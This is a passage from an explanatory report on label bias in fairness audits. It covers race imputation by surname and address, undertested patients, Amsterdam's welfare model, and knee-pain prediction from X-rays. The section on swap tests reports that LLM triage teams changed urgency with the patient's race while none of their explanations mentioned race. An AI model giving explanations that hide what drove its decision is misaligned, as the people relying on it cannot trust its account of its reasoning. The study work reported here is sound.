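Every available reference outcome has faults. HbA1c, the blood sugar measure from the 2019 hospital study, can mislead in both directions, even though it seems objective. The review *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States* cites a study of people without diabetes in which HbA1c was 0.19 percentage points higher in African Americans than in white people. The gap in the hospital study was 0.6 points, so a difference of this kind might explain about a third of it.

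G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition, makes HbA1c artificially low. *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent* estimates that 1 in 7 Black men in the UK have the deficiency, and that doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes an average of 4.1 years later in men who have it. An auditor who used only HbA1c would overlook some of these men's needs.

Neither problem affects a blood pressure reading. If blood pressure and kidney function show the same gap as HbA1c, a fault in the HbA1c test can't be the whole explanation. Agreement between outcomes is much weaker evidence when they share a fault. Diagnoses, prescriptions and planned operations share one because they all depend on the patient seeing a doctor.

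### Estimating race from a name and address

Some organisations have chosen not to record race, and the *Playbook* advises them to start recording it if they can. The law prevents others from doing so. US lenders generally may not ask credit card or car loan applicants about their race, although they must ask mortgage applicants.

Auditors then usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the area where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that someone with surname s in area g belongs to group r:

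P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum covers all groups r′. P(r | s) comes from US Census surname tables, and P(g | r) is the share of all people in group r who live in area g.

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 10 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 other Americans. For someone with that surname in that neighbourhood, the term for Black is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the term for everyone else is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The probability that this person is Black is therefore 3/(3 + 1.4), or about 68%.

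A version called BIFSG also uses first names. If 4 in every 1,000 Black people and 2 in every 1,000 others have this person's first name, the terms become 3 × 4 = 12 and 1.4 × 2 = 2.8, and the probability rises to 81%.

Both methods assume that, within a racial group, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. Xin and colleagues point out that this is often false, for example because relatives with the same surname live near each other. About 10% of people have surnames that are missing from the Census table, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), and standard BISG treats these surnames as uninformative. A woman who took her husband's surname may have a name that reflects his race instead of hers. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias depends on how common such marriages are,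 how much the surname lowers the woman's estimated probability of belonging to her own group, and how much her outcomes differ from those of other women in the group.

Few other countries publish the necessary tables. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that needs only lists of names typical of each group.

### How estimated race distorts a gap

BISG can be fairly accurate for individuals and still give the wrong gap between groups. A US regulator used it to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics said that the method exaggerates disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain how it can do this in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, using the example of a lender that approves everyone with a high income and nobody with a low one.

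| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 people | 30 people | All |
| Low income | 30 people | 70 people | None |

The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so the true gap is 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the applicants' neighbourhoods might assign each applicant to the more common group in their neighbourhood. All the successful applicants would then count as A and all the unsuccessful ones as B, and the gap would appear to be 100 points.

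Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group instead. Each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the right answer here, 40 points, because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group.

Weighting also fails when neighbours are treated differently depending on their group. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the lender approves people in B slightly more often than their neighbours in A. The true gap is 10 points, but assigning everyone to the likelier group gives an estimate of 46, and weighting gives 18. If the lender approved people in B less often than their neighbours in A, weighting would make the gap look too small. In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to groups generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended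 heavily on how certain the auditor had to be before assigning someone. Weighting tended to understate the gap.

Many audits use regressions that adjust for other differences between people but treat estimated race as if it were known. Xin and colleagues show that each group's estimate is then a blend of the true figures for several groups. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are really white, and the mistakes are random, a true difference of $100 in insurance premiums appears to be about $80. In practice, the mistakes aren't random: Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to local car insurance premiums and found that the mistakes varied with a neighbourhood's racial make-up and income. Estimated race could therefore make a gap look either smaller or larger than it was.

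### Bounds in place of a single figure

Two inaccurate estimates can be more useful than one if an auditor knows whether each method's estimate is too high or too low. In a hypothetical example, a tax agency audits residents of two neighbourhoods, North and South.

| Neighbourhood | Black residents | Of whom audited | Other residents | Of whom audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 54 | 100 | 4 |
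| South | 100 | 4 | 900 | 18 |

The agency audits 5.8% of Black residents and 2.2% of others, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. The auditor doesn't know anyone's race, only that North is 90% Black with an audit rate of 5.8% and that South is 10% Black with an audit rate of 2.2%.

Weighting gives a gap of 2.9 points. This estimate is too low because the agency audits Black residents more often than their neighbours, and weighting treats neighbours as identical. Alternatively, the auditor can draw a straight line through the two neighbourhoods. The audit rate rises by 3.6 points as the probability of being Black rises from 10% to 90%, so it would rise by 4.5 points from 0% to 100%. This estimate is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to race, but the agency also audits people of the same race more often in North than in South. The true gap lies between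 2.9 and 4.5 points.

Elzayn and colleagues used this approach to study US tax audits, with probabilities from BIFSG. Weighting gave a gap in audit rates of 0.81 percentage points between Black and other taxpayers, and the straight line gave 1.34. To check that the true gap should lie between these figures, the team matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. They found both necessary patterns. Black taxpayers were audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and among people of the same race, those with higher estimated probabilities were audited more often. The upper bound was less reliable for people who don't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, and in North Carolina the true gap for that group was slightly above it.

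The study covered so many returns that random variation caused very little error. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure was 0.81 to 0.82, so an auditor who reported only that estimate and its interval would have seemed almost certain of a number that could be half a point too low.

Bounds can also be too wide to help. Elzayn and colleagues found that a method from Kallus and others, which allows for every possibility consistent with the data, couldn't establish which group the IRS audited more. They got a useful answer by adding assumptions, which they could defend because they had a sample of people whose race they knew.

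### When untested people count as healthy

A missing outcome is harder to notice than missing race, because analysts often fill it in without saying so. Many medical models learn from test results, and their developers record untested patients as not having the disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that developers have a reason for this, since a model trained only on tested patients might work only for the few people doctors already suspect are ill. But if doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, the records make that group look healthier than it is. A model trained on those records can then lead doctors to keep testing that group too little, so its illnesses remain unrecorded.

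For example, only 50% to 60% of US adults who qualify for diabetes screening reported a recent blood sugar test, and the rate was lower among people with low incomes or limited access to care, according to *Use of Automated Machine Learning to Detect Undiagnosed Diabetes in US Adults*.

UK Biobank, a large British health study, tested its participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor thought they needed it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of diabetes or treatment for it. The records were not missing at random. Among people with diabetes-range results, 99% of those whose family doctor had tested them in the previous year had a record, compared with 39% of those without such a test. Some of that difference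 arises because people with a diagnosis get regular tests.

The researchers then trained two models on the same inputs. One learned from recorded diagnoses, the other from the measured blood sugar of people without a diagnosis. Each selected 10% of undiagnosed people for testing. The model trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range blood sugar than the other. Both models found the same share of cases among white participants, but among non-white participants the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of cases and the other found 89%.

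The second model achieved this by choosing 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, and only about 3% of those it chose had diabetes-range results. HbA1c tends to be higher in Black and South Asian people at the same blood sugar level, so some of the extra cases may not be real. A single test is also weak evidence. Of 23 people who still had no diagnosis when UK Biobank tested them again some years later, only 43% were still in the diabetes range. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the finding that the label changed who got selected.

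Missing records can hide a larger share of illness in the majority group than in a minority group. Among people with measured anaemia, 57% of non-white participants had a record of it, compared with 36% of white participants. Waiting for later diagnoses isn't a reliable solution. Of the anaemia models Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who had anaemia when they joined the study.

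### Filling in the missing outcomes

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people with the same score. A clinic has tested 600 people in A and found diabetes in 60, and has tested 200 in B and found it in 30. The auditor's estimate of how common diabetes is in each group depends on what the auditor assumes about the people who weren't tested.

| Method | Rate in A | Rate in B | What it assumes |
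|---|---|---|---|
| Count untested people as healthy | 6% | 3% | No untested person has diabetes |
| Look only at tested people | 10% | 15% | Tested people are typical of their group |
| Worst-case bounds | 6% to 46% | 3% to 83% | Nothing about untested people |
| Narrower bounds | 6% to 10% | 3% to 15% | Untested people are no likelier to have diabetes than tested people |
| Test 200 untested people in each group at random, finding 8 cases in A and 24 in B | 7.6% | 12.6% | The people who agree to a test are typical of untested people |

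Counting untested people as healthy makes group A look sicker, but with the random sample, group B looks sicker by 5 percentage points, plus or minus about 4.

Random sampling needs weaker assumptions than the other methods that give a single answer, so an organisation should use it where it can. The IRS uses random audits, which made up about 2% of all audits for 2014, though even a thorough audit can miss hidden income. Random sampling also costs money and burdens people the organisation has no particular reason to select. Some decisions are too serious to randomise, such as releasing defendants at random to find out how many would commit a crime.

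However, courts have both strict and lenient judges, and often assign cases to them more or less at random. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses this variation to study bail decisions in New York City. For each racial group, it tracks how the misconduct rate among released defendants changes from strict judges to lenient ones, then extends the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The result is an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants in the group, including those whom real judges detained.

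The same idea could work at the clinic. Suppose some doctors test 20% of their patients in group B and find diabetes in 15% of those they test, while others test 80% and find it in 13%. Extending a straight line through these points gives an estimated rate of about 12% if doctors tested everyone. This takes little extra work because it uses decisions that people have already made. But it depends on patients being assigned to doctors as if at random, and on the trend continuing beyond the highest testing rate. If no doctor tests more than half of their patients, the estimate depends largely on a guess about the shape of the line.

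Another option is to train a model to predict the missing outcomes, which *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explores for lending and similar decisions. This approach works only if untested people have the same risk as tested people with the same records. That assumption is doubtful in medicine, because doctors often order a test based on something they saw or heard that isn't in the record.

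Worst-case bounds avoid all of these assumptions but are often too wide to use. An auditor can narrow them by assuming a limit on how much any unrecorded factor could matter. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) does this for COVID-19 treatment. Its finding that Black and white patients had unequal access to treatment would hold unless some unrecorded factor influenced treatment more than diabetes did. Readers can then judge whether such a factor is likely.

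### Comparing labels with AEquity

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels before an organisation has enough data for a full audit. AEquity trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and tracks how quickly the errors shrink as it trains on more records. From this, it estimates how many records a model would need to learn each group's data. If the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differ, the label has probably picked out different kinds of patients in the two groups.

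In the health cost data, this measure differed by 0.47 between high-risk Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but did not clearly differ when the label was chronic conditions. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 0.47 means one group needed about 39% more records than the other. The AEquity results therefore supported using chronic conditions as the label, as the 2019 study did, with data from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total.

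The researchers accept that AEquity can't identify the cause of a difference. It also has no measure of need to compare the labels with, so it could pass a label that is equally wrong for both groups, or fail a good label if one group's illnesses really are more varied. AEquity is useful for deciding which labels to examine first, but the auditor still has to draw the plot against reference outcomes.

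### Swap tests on language models

Language models are easy to test in another way. An auditor can write several versions of a case that differ only in a word such as "Black" or "white", and check whether the model's answer changes. The auditor doesn't need real outcomes, and already knows the group in each version because they wrote it.

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) reports a swap test of AI teams that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. The test used 120 real cases and five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. Each team had five copies of one model, which answered separately, discussed the case for two rounds and then settled on a decision. The researchers tested 20 combinations of model and discussion format, using four formats that included letting every copy read all the others' answers or only one other's.

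Before any discussion, changing the race label changed the urgency level in 6% to 11% of comparisons, usually giving the Black version more urgent care. Llama rated the Black version more urgent 99 times and the white version more urgent 11 times. The final decisions also gave the Black version more urgent care on average in all 20 combinations. The average gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale, which is like moving 2 to 7 of every 100 Black patients up one level.

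Accuracy was almost the same for both versions, so an auditor who compared only error rates would probably have missed this. The models' explanations would not have helped either, since Wang and colleagues checked 1,983 of them from cases where the race label had changed the decision, and none mentioned race. Telling the models to correct their own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the text eliminates the gap completely, because the versions are then identical. Because there were only 120 cases, all from one source, the consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

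Results can also vary by type of decision. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a tool that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day, on 100 emergency cases with 20 different labels. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent, but its advice on mental-health screening differed sharply between labels. A model may also react to a proxy in the input even when nobody states the patient's race, and changing only the word "Black" would not reveal this. Zhang (2026) examines this problem in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*.

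A swap test cannot detect a bad target, because it compares a person's score with the score of an altered copy of that person, not with what the person needs. The algorithm in the 2019 hospital study didn't use race, so changing a patient's race would have left the score the same, and the algorithm would have passed. In the earlier insurer example, someone in group B with a need of 6 has a predicted cost of $4,200. If an auditor relabels that person as a member of A but leaves the medical bills unchanged, the prediction is still $4,200, while real members of A with the same need have a predicted cost of $6,000.

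An accurate model can also fail an audit that checks whether similar patients of different races get the same recommendation. The diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained was accurate for every group only when it used race as an input, so it can recommend a diabetes test for an Asian patient but not for a white patient of the same age and body mass index.

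## Why changing the training data or inputs leaves the problem in place

When an audit finds that a score treats two groups differently, developers often keep the label and instead collect more data on the disadvantaged group, give its records more weight, delete inputs that reveal group membership, or force the model to select both groups at equal rates. These changes can solve other problems, but they seldom correct a biased label.

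In the earlier example, groups A and B have the same needs, but a year's care costs $1,000 per unit of need in A and $700 in B. The insurer predicts cost from diagnoses, last year's bills and other records, and admits everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 or more. The table shows how many people from each group would get a place after each change.

| Change | Places for A | Places for B |
|---|---|---|
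| None | 300 | 50 |
| Collect ten times as many records from B | 300 | 50 |
| Count each record from B twice | 300 | 50 |
| Delete the group variable | 300 | 50 |
| Delete postcodes as well | 300 | 50 |
| Delete everything except a direct measure of need | 150 | 150 |
| Require equal sensitivity, measured against cost | 300 | 50 |
| Require equal selection rates | 175 | 175 |

### More data and heavier weights

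With few records from group B, the insurer might estimate the group's costs badly. If the cost per unit of need has a standard deviation of $300 across patients, the estimate has a standard error of $60 with a sample of 25 and $6 with a sample of 2,500. The larger sample brings the estimate closer to B's average of $700, but the insurer would have to use $1,000 to rank people in B correctly. Giving B's records more weight has no effect, because the model can already fit each group's costs exactly from last year's bills.

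Collecting more data can make a model's bias worse if the labels are biased. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) found this in simulations and real data for methods that choose which people to collect labels for next. Some of these methods collect more data on the group for which the model performs worst. They could pick the wrong group because they measured performance against the biased labels.

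Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged good training data to compare missing records with wrong labels. The table gives the gap in sensitivity between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points, measured on undamaged test data. The last column shows how well a model could identify the disadvantaged group from the other inputs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Favourable label and disadvantaged group | Good data | Whole group removed | 20% of its favourable labels flipped | All of them flipped | How well inputs reveal the group |
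|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| High income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Low local crime, non-white communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Skin disease, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| No reoffence, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
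| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Removing the whole group from the training data significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, while flipping all of the group's favourable labels did so in six. In the other two, group membership was hardest to predict from the inputs. The models could not easily distinguish the groups, so the wrong labels lowered sensitivity for the advantaged group too.

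With 20% of labels flipped, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the training data left out the disadvantaged group. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, but the two-group example shows how leaving a group out can shrink the gap. Suppose the insurer's only inputs are need and postcode, and postcode reveals the group. A model trained only on A learns a price of $1,000 per unit and, applied to everyone, admits 300 people from each group. If B's records are added, the model learns the lower price for B's postcodes and admits only 50 people from B.

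Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups mainly to test models, since training on it often brings little improvement. They do not conclude that developers should leave groups out.

### Deleting inputs

The algorithm in the 2019 hospital study was biased even though it did not use race. Deleting the group variable does not help in the two-group example either, because the model can still predict each person's cost from last year's bills.

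Developers may then search for inputs that correlate with the group, but they can easily miss the input that causes the gap. In the example, the correlation between group and last year's bill is only about 0.3, because most of the variation in bills comes from need. A developer who deleted inputs with correlations above 0.5 would keep the bills, and the whole gap in access to care would remain. Developers can also end up removing good inputs this way. Black patients in the hospital study had more chronic conditions, so the number of conditions correlates with race, but it is also some of the best information on need.

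Deleting inputs does work if the remaining ones measure only need. People in A and B with the same need then have identical inputs, so the model must give them the same score. Since the groups are the same size, its best prediction is the average of the two prices, $850 per unit of need. People with a need of 8 score $6,800 and get a place, while those with a need of 6 score $5,100 and don't. The programme takes 150 people from each group, and the insurer could lower the cut-off to fill the other 50 places. The label is as biased as before, but the bias no longer affects the ranking. Label bias therefore affects decisions through inputs that reflect the gap in access, such as past spending.

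In practice, few inputs measure need so cleanly, since even a diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the input most correlated with the group greatly reduced the gap in predicted income between married and unmarried people. Doing the same for race made hardly any difference to the gap in predicted employment, where the inputs were only weak proxies for race.

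Proxies are especially hard to remove from written material. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points. Their models learned from embeddings (long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text) and a few other facts, not including gender. A separate model could still recover gender from the embeddings almost perfectly.

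For labels biased in this way, Isley and colleagues show that:

Model's bias towards men = bias without the altered labels + 2b × g

Here g is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is a man rises when someone changes only the names, pronouns and other signs of gender from female to male. In their data g was 0.91, so the models would reproduce about 91% of the bias in the labels. If b is 1, the labels favour men by 2 points and the model's scores shift towards men by 1.82 points.

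Removing signs of gender from the text often leaves traces in the embeddings. Mathematically removing everything that correlates with gender forces men and women to have equal average scores and can penalise good applicants. Isley and colleagues instead had a language model rate each application on hundreds of criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and trained only on those ratings. The resulting models had smaller gender gaps and chose applicants with higher original scores. This comes close to the exception in which inputs measure only need, although the researchers had added the bias themselves and made it depend only on gender.

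Their results also suggest that leaving out too much information can introduce bias. Even when trained on the original scores, the model that used embeddings favoured the female version of an application by 0.64 points, give or take 0.56. The embeddings probably missed some relevant quality that was more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute. Race can similarly compensate for poor data when used as an input, which the next section covers.

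### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Analysts often give a model every input they have, on the assumption that useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can be wrong when the label is a proxy. Let T be the ideal target, Y the proxy label, X the inputs already in the model and Z an extra input. The simple model predicts S = E[Y | X], and the full model predicts F = E[Y | X, Z]. Then:

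E[(F − T)²] − E[(S − T)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(F, T | X)]

The left side is how much worse the full model predicts the truth. The two variance terms together give the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher scores from the full model also have higher true values. If they don't, the extra input worsens predictions of the truth even though it improves predictions of the proxy.

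The two-group example fits the equation exactly. X is need, Z is the group, and T is $1,000 times need. Adding the group to the model reduces the mean squared error in predicting cost from 522,000 to zero. It also raises the mean squared error in predicting T by the same amount, from 522,000 to 1,044,000. The covariance is zero because people with the same need have the same T.

When the prediction is linear in Z, a simpler rule applies. Analysts should leave Z out if, among people with the same other inputs, its correlations with the proxy and the truth have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the truth. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the equation implies that Z also does harm if it is associated with a change in the truth less than half as large as the change it predicts in the proxy. For example, an input that adds $100 to predicted cost should be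 associated with at least $50 of extra need.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use policing to illustrate how a feature can be related to arrests and to offending in opposite directions. Suppose that police make an arrest for one offence in four in a heavily policed area and one in ten elsewhere. Two people, one from each area, have two past arrests each, which suggests about 8 past offences by the person in the heavily policed area and 20 by the other. Suppose also that people tend to move halfway back towards an average of 12 offences. The person in the heavily policed area will then probably go on to commit 10 offences and be arrested 2.5 times, while the other will commit 16 and be arrested 1.6 times. Adding the area to a model that predicts arrests correctly raises the first person's predicted arrests, even though that person will probably commit fewer offences.

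The researchers also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. A model without the location of the arrest predicted offending better if they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas offended less. If they assumed that those people offended enough more, a model with location predicted better. An analyst can calculate how location correlates with arrests, but needs information from outside the arrest data to determine how it correlates with offending.

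The health data from the 2019 study include a better outcome measure than cost. By that measure, a cost model did better when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed 22 of its 150 inputs, leaving only current health. The removed inputs covered both past costs and demographics, so the result does not show which of these made the full model worse. For organisations without such data, they suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample and using it to choose the inputs, even if the sample is too small to train a model on.

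If the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the inputs, more inputs are generally better. The case for leaving inputs out depends on the label being biased.

### When fairness constraints recover the right answer

Requiring equal selection rates helped in the two-group example because the groups had the same needs. Requiring equal sensitivity changed nothing, because sensitivity was measured against cost and the programme already reached 100% of high-cost people in both groups.

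*Recovering from Biased Data* shows that requiring equal sensitivity can still correct some kinds of label bias. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, of whom 300 qualify for help, and the inputs identify those 300 perfectly. Clerks label everyone in A correctly but wrongly mark a random 180 of the 300 in B as not qualifying. Most qualifying people in B now have a negative label, so a model that makes the fewest errors on these labels rejects everyone in B who qualifies.

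If the model must have equal sensitivity in both groups, it can reject everyone in B only by also rejecting everyone in A, which adds 300 errors. If it accepts all 300 in A, it must also accept all 120 people in B with a positive label. Those 120 are scattered at random among the 300 in B who qualify, so the model has to accept all 300. The other 180 are counted as errors because they lack a positive label, although accepting them is correct.

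Blum and Stangl prove that this works for any amount of random mislabelling short of 100%, provided that group B makes up no more than a third of the data and the best possible rule is wrong for fewer than a quarter of people. It fails if false positive rates must also be equal, because the right decisions in the example would have an apparent false positive rate of 20% in B and zero in A.

The insurer's labels violate the assumption that errors are random. They miss everyone in B with a need of 6 or 8 but nobody with a need of 10, so accepting only those with a need of 10 appears to give perfect sensitivity.

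The proof also assumes that the same share of each group truly qualifies. Suppose instead that the best possible rule selects 30% of A and 10% of B, and is wrong for 10% of the people it selects and 10% of those it rejects. In A, 27% of people qualify and are selected, while 7% qualify and are rejected, so sensitivity is 79%. In B, 9% qualify and are selected, and another 9% qualify and are rejected, so sensitivity is 50%. Requiring equal sensitivity would exclude this rule even if every label were correct.

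Reweighting has a similar weakness. Blum and Stangl's version gives B's positive records more weight until positives are as common as in A, so it treats any real difference in need as bias. It can also miss bias completely. Suppose 25% of people qualify in each group, which is 100 of the 400 people in B. If half of those 100 are wrongly labeled negative and two thirds of the other 300 are missing from the data, the data contain 200 people from B, 50 of them labeled positive. The rate is still 25%, so the method changes nothing.

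Sharma extends the theory to other kinds of data and models. The general result still requires the most accurate model to satisfy the fairness constraint on the true data, which nobody can check using biased labels alone. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) corrects labels by specifying how often they are wrong in each group. These rates come from expert knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and correct labels. If a developer tries to learn the rates and the right model together from biased data, more than one combination fits equally well.

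Without such information, closing a measured gap is risky because it could widen the true one. In experiments in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, training outlines that were too large produced a measured gap of 8.3 percentage points when the true gap was 1.7. Outlines that were too small made the measured gap smaller than the true one.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried several of these fixes on one system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. Lighthouse published the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and the Pulitzer Center republished it as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

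The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, in which staff had judged whether an application was worth investigating. It admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck them, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city had chosen to compare the share of each whole group wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Among only the applicants the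 model flagged, the disparity was reversed, with 39.6% of Dutch applicants flagged wrongly compared with 33.3% of non-Dutch applicants.

The city reweighted the training data to fix the gap. Among applications labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other applications. The gap on its chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, as did the gap between parents and other applicants. The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register listed its bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach.

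In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot in November, having spent an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 on consultants.

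The excess investigations probably happened because the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Reweighting had changed how much each past judgement counted without making any of them more accurate, so biased labels may have contributed. But the applicants may also have changed, and with so few applications, some of the reversal could be chance. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a fix tuned on one set of applications can fail on the next than that biased labels caused the failure.

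After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city had found in its own analysis that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

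## Repairing a biased target

After Amsterdam's reweighting, the model still learned from the same past judgements. To repair a biased target, an organisation has to find a better label, correct the errors in the old one, or change how staff use the scores. The table lists six repairs in the order an organisation should usually try them. Better labels come first because the later repairs depend on knowing how wrong the old label is.

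| Repair | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on a closer label | A recorded outcome closer to the ideal target | The new label is also biased, though less so |
| Combine several labels | Labels with different faults | A fault that all the labels share remains |
| Collect the missing measurement | Money, time, and people chosen without regard to past decisions | Few people respond, or their answers are biased too |
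| Model the label's errors | Error rates for each group, from outside the training data | Wrong rates correct too little or too much |
| Change the decision rule | Scores that rank people correctly within each group | The groups really do differ in need |
| Stop using the system | A better way to decide | The replacement is just as biased |

### Closer and combined labels

In the example with groups A and B, the insurer could predict recorded illness instead of cost. Suppose doctors record all the need in group A but only 90% of it in group B. With a cut-off of 6, the programme would take 300 people from A, as before, and 150 from B instead of 50. Another 150 people in B with a need of 6 would still miss out, because doctors would have recorded only 5.4.

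Averaging recorded illness with cost would understate need in B by 20%, which is worse than using recorded illness alone. Combining labels makes more sense when nobody knows which label is better, or when the programme has two aims, as with the index of health and cost that the manufacturer tested after the 2019 hospital study.

### Asking patients how much their knees hurt

Sometimes the best repair is to use a measurement that the people affected supply themselves. Radiologists use X-rays to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses something inside the knee. Physical therapy or surgery can help only with causes inside the knee.

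A 2021 study tested these explanations by changing the label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses it as a case study of machine learning designed to remedy health disparities. The researchers had X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Black patients' pain averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients to predict the pain in each knee from the X-ray alone, then tested it on the other 1,295 patients.

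| Gap in reported pain | Share explained by radiologists' grades | Share explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Between lower-income and other patients | 16% | 32% |
| Between patients without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

Adjusting for the grade reduced the racial gap from 10.6 points to 9.7, while adjusting for the model's score reduced it to 6.1, a drop of 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%).

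The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. When trained without any Black patients, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while models trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much. More data on a disadvantaged group does little good when the label is biased, but it helped here, where the label was better.

Reported pain has its own biases, because it depends on stress and mood, and people may answer the same questionnaire differently. The design gives some protection because stress that leaves no trace on an X-ray can't directly affect the model's score, though it could do so indirectly if the image reveals, for example, a patient's race or weight. The model predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. Adjusting for all three characteristics only modestly reduced the coefficient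 linking the model's score to pain, from 0.94 to 0.83.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* raises another concern. In an experiment on the same collection of X-rays, models appeared to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, probably by using differences between X-ray machines and clinics. The knee pain researchers had tested for this by training their model on four of the five recruitment sites and testing it on the fifth. On average, the model then explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Differences between clinics therefore can't explain most of the result, but other shortcuts might, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the model used.

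The study is good evidence that X-rays contain signs of pain that the grade misses, but much weaker evidence about treatment. In a simulation, using the model's score instead of the grade to judge severity doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. Nobody tested whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

### Correcting a label's known errors

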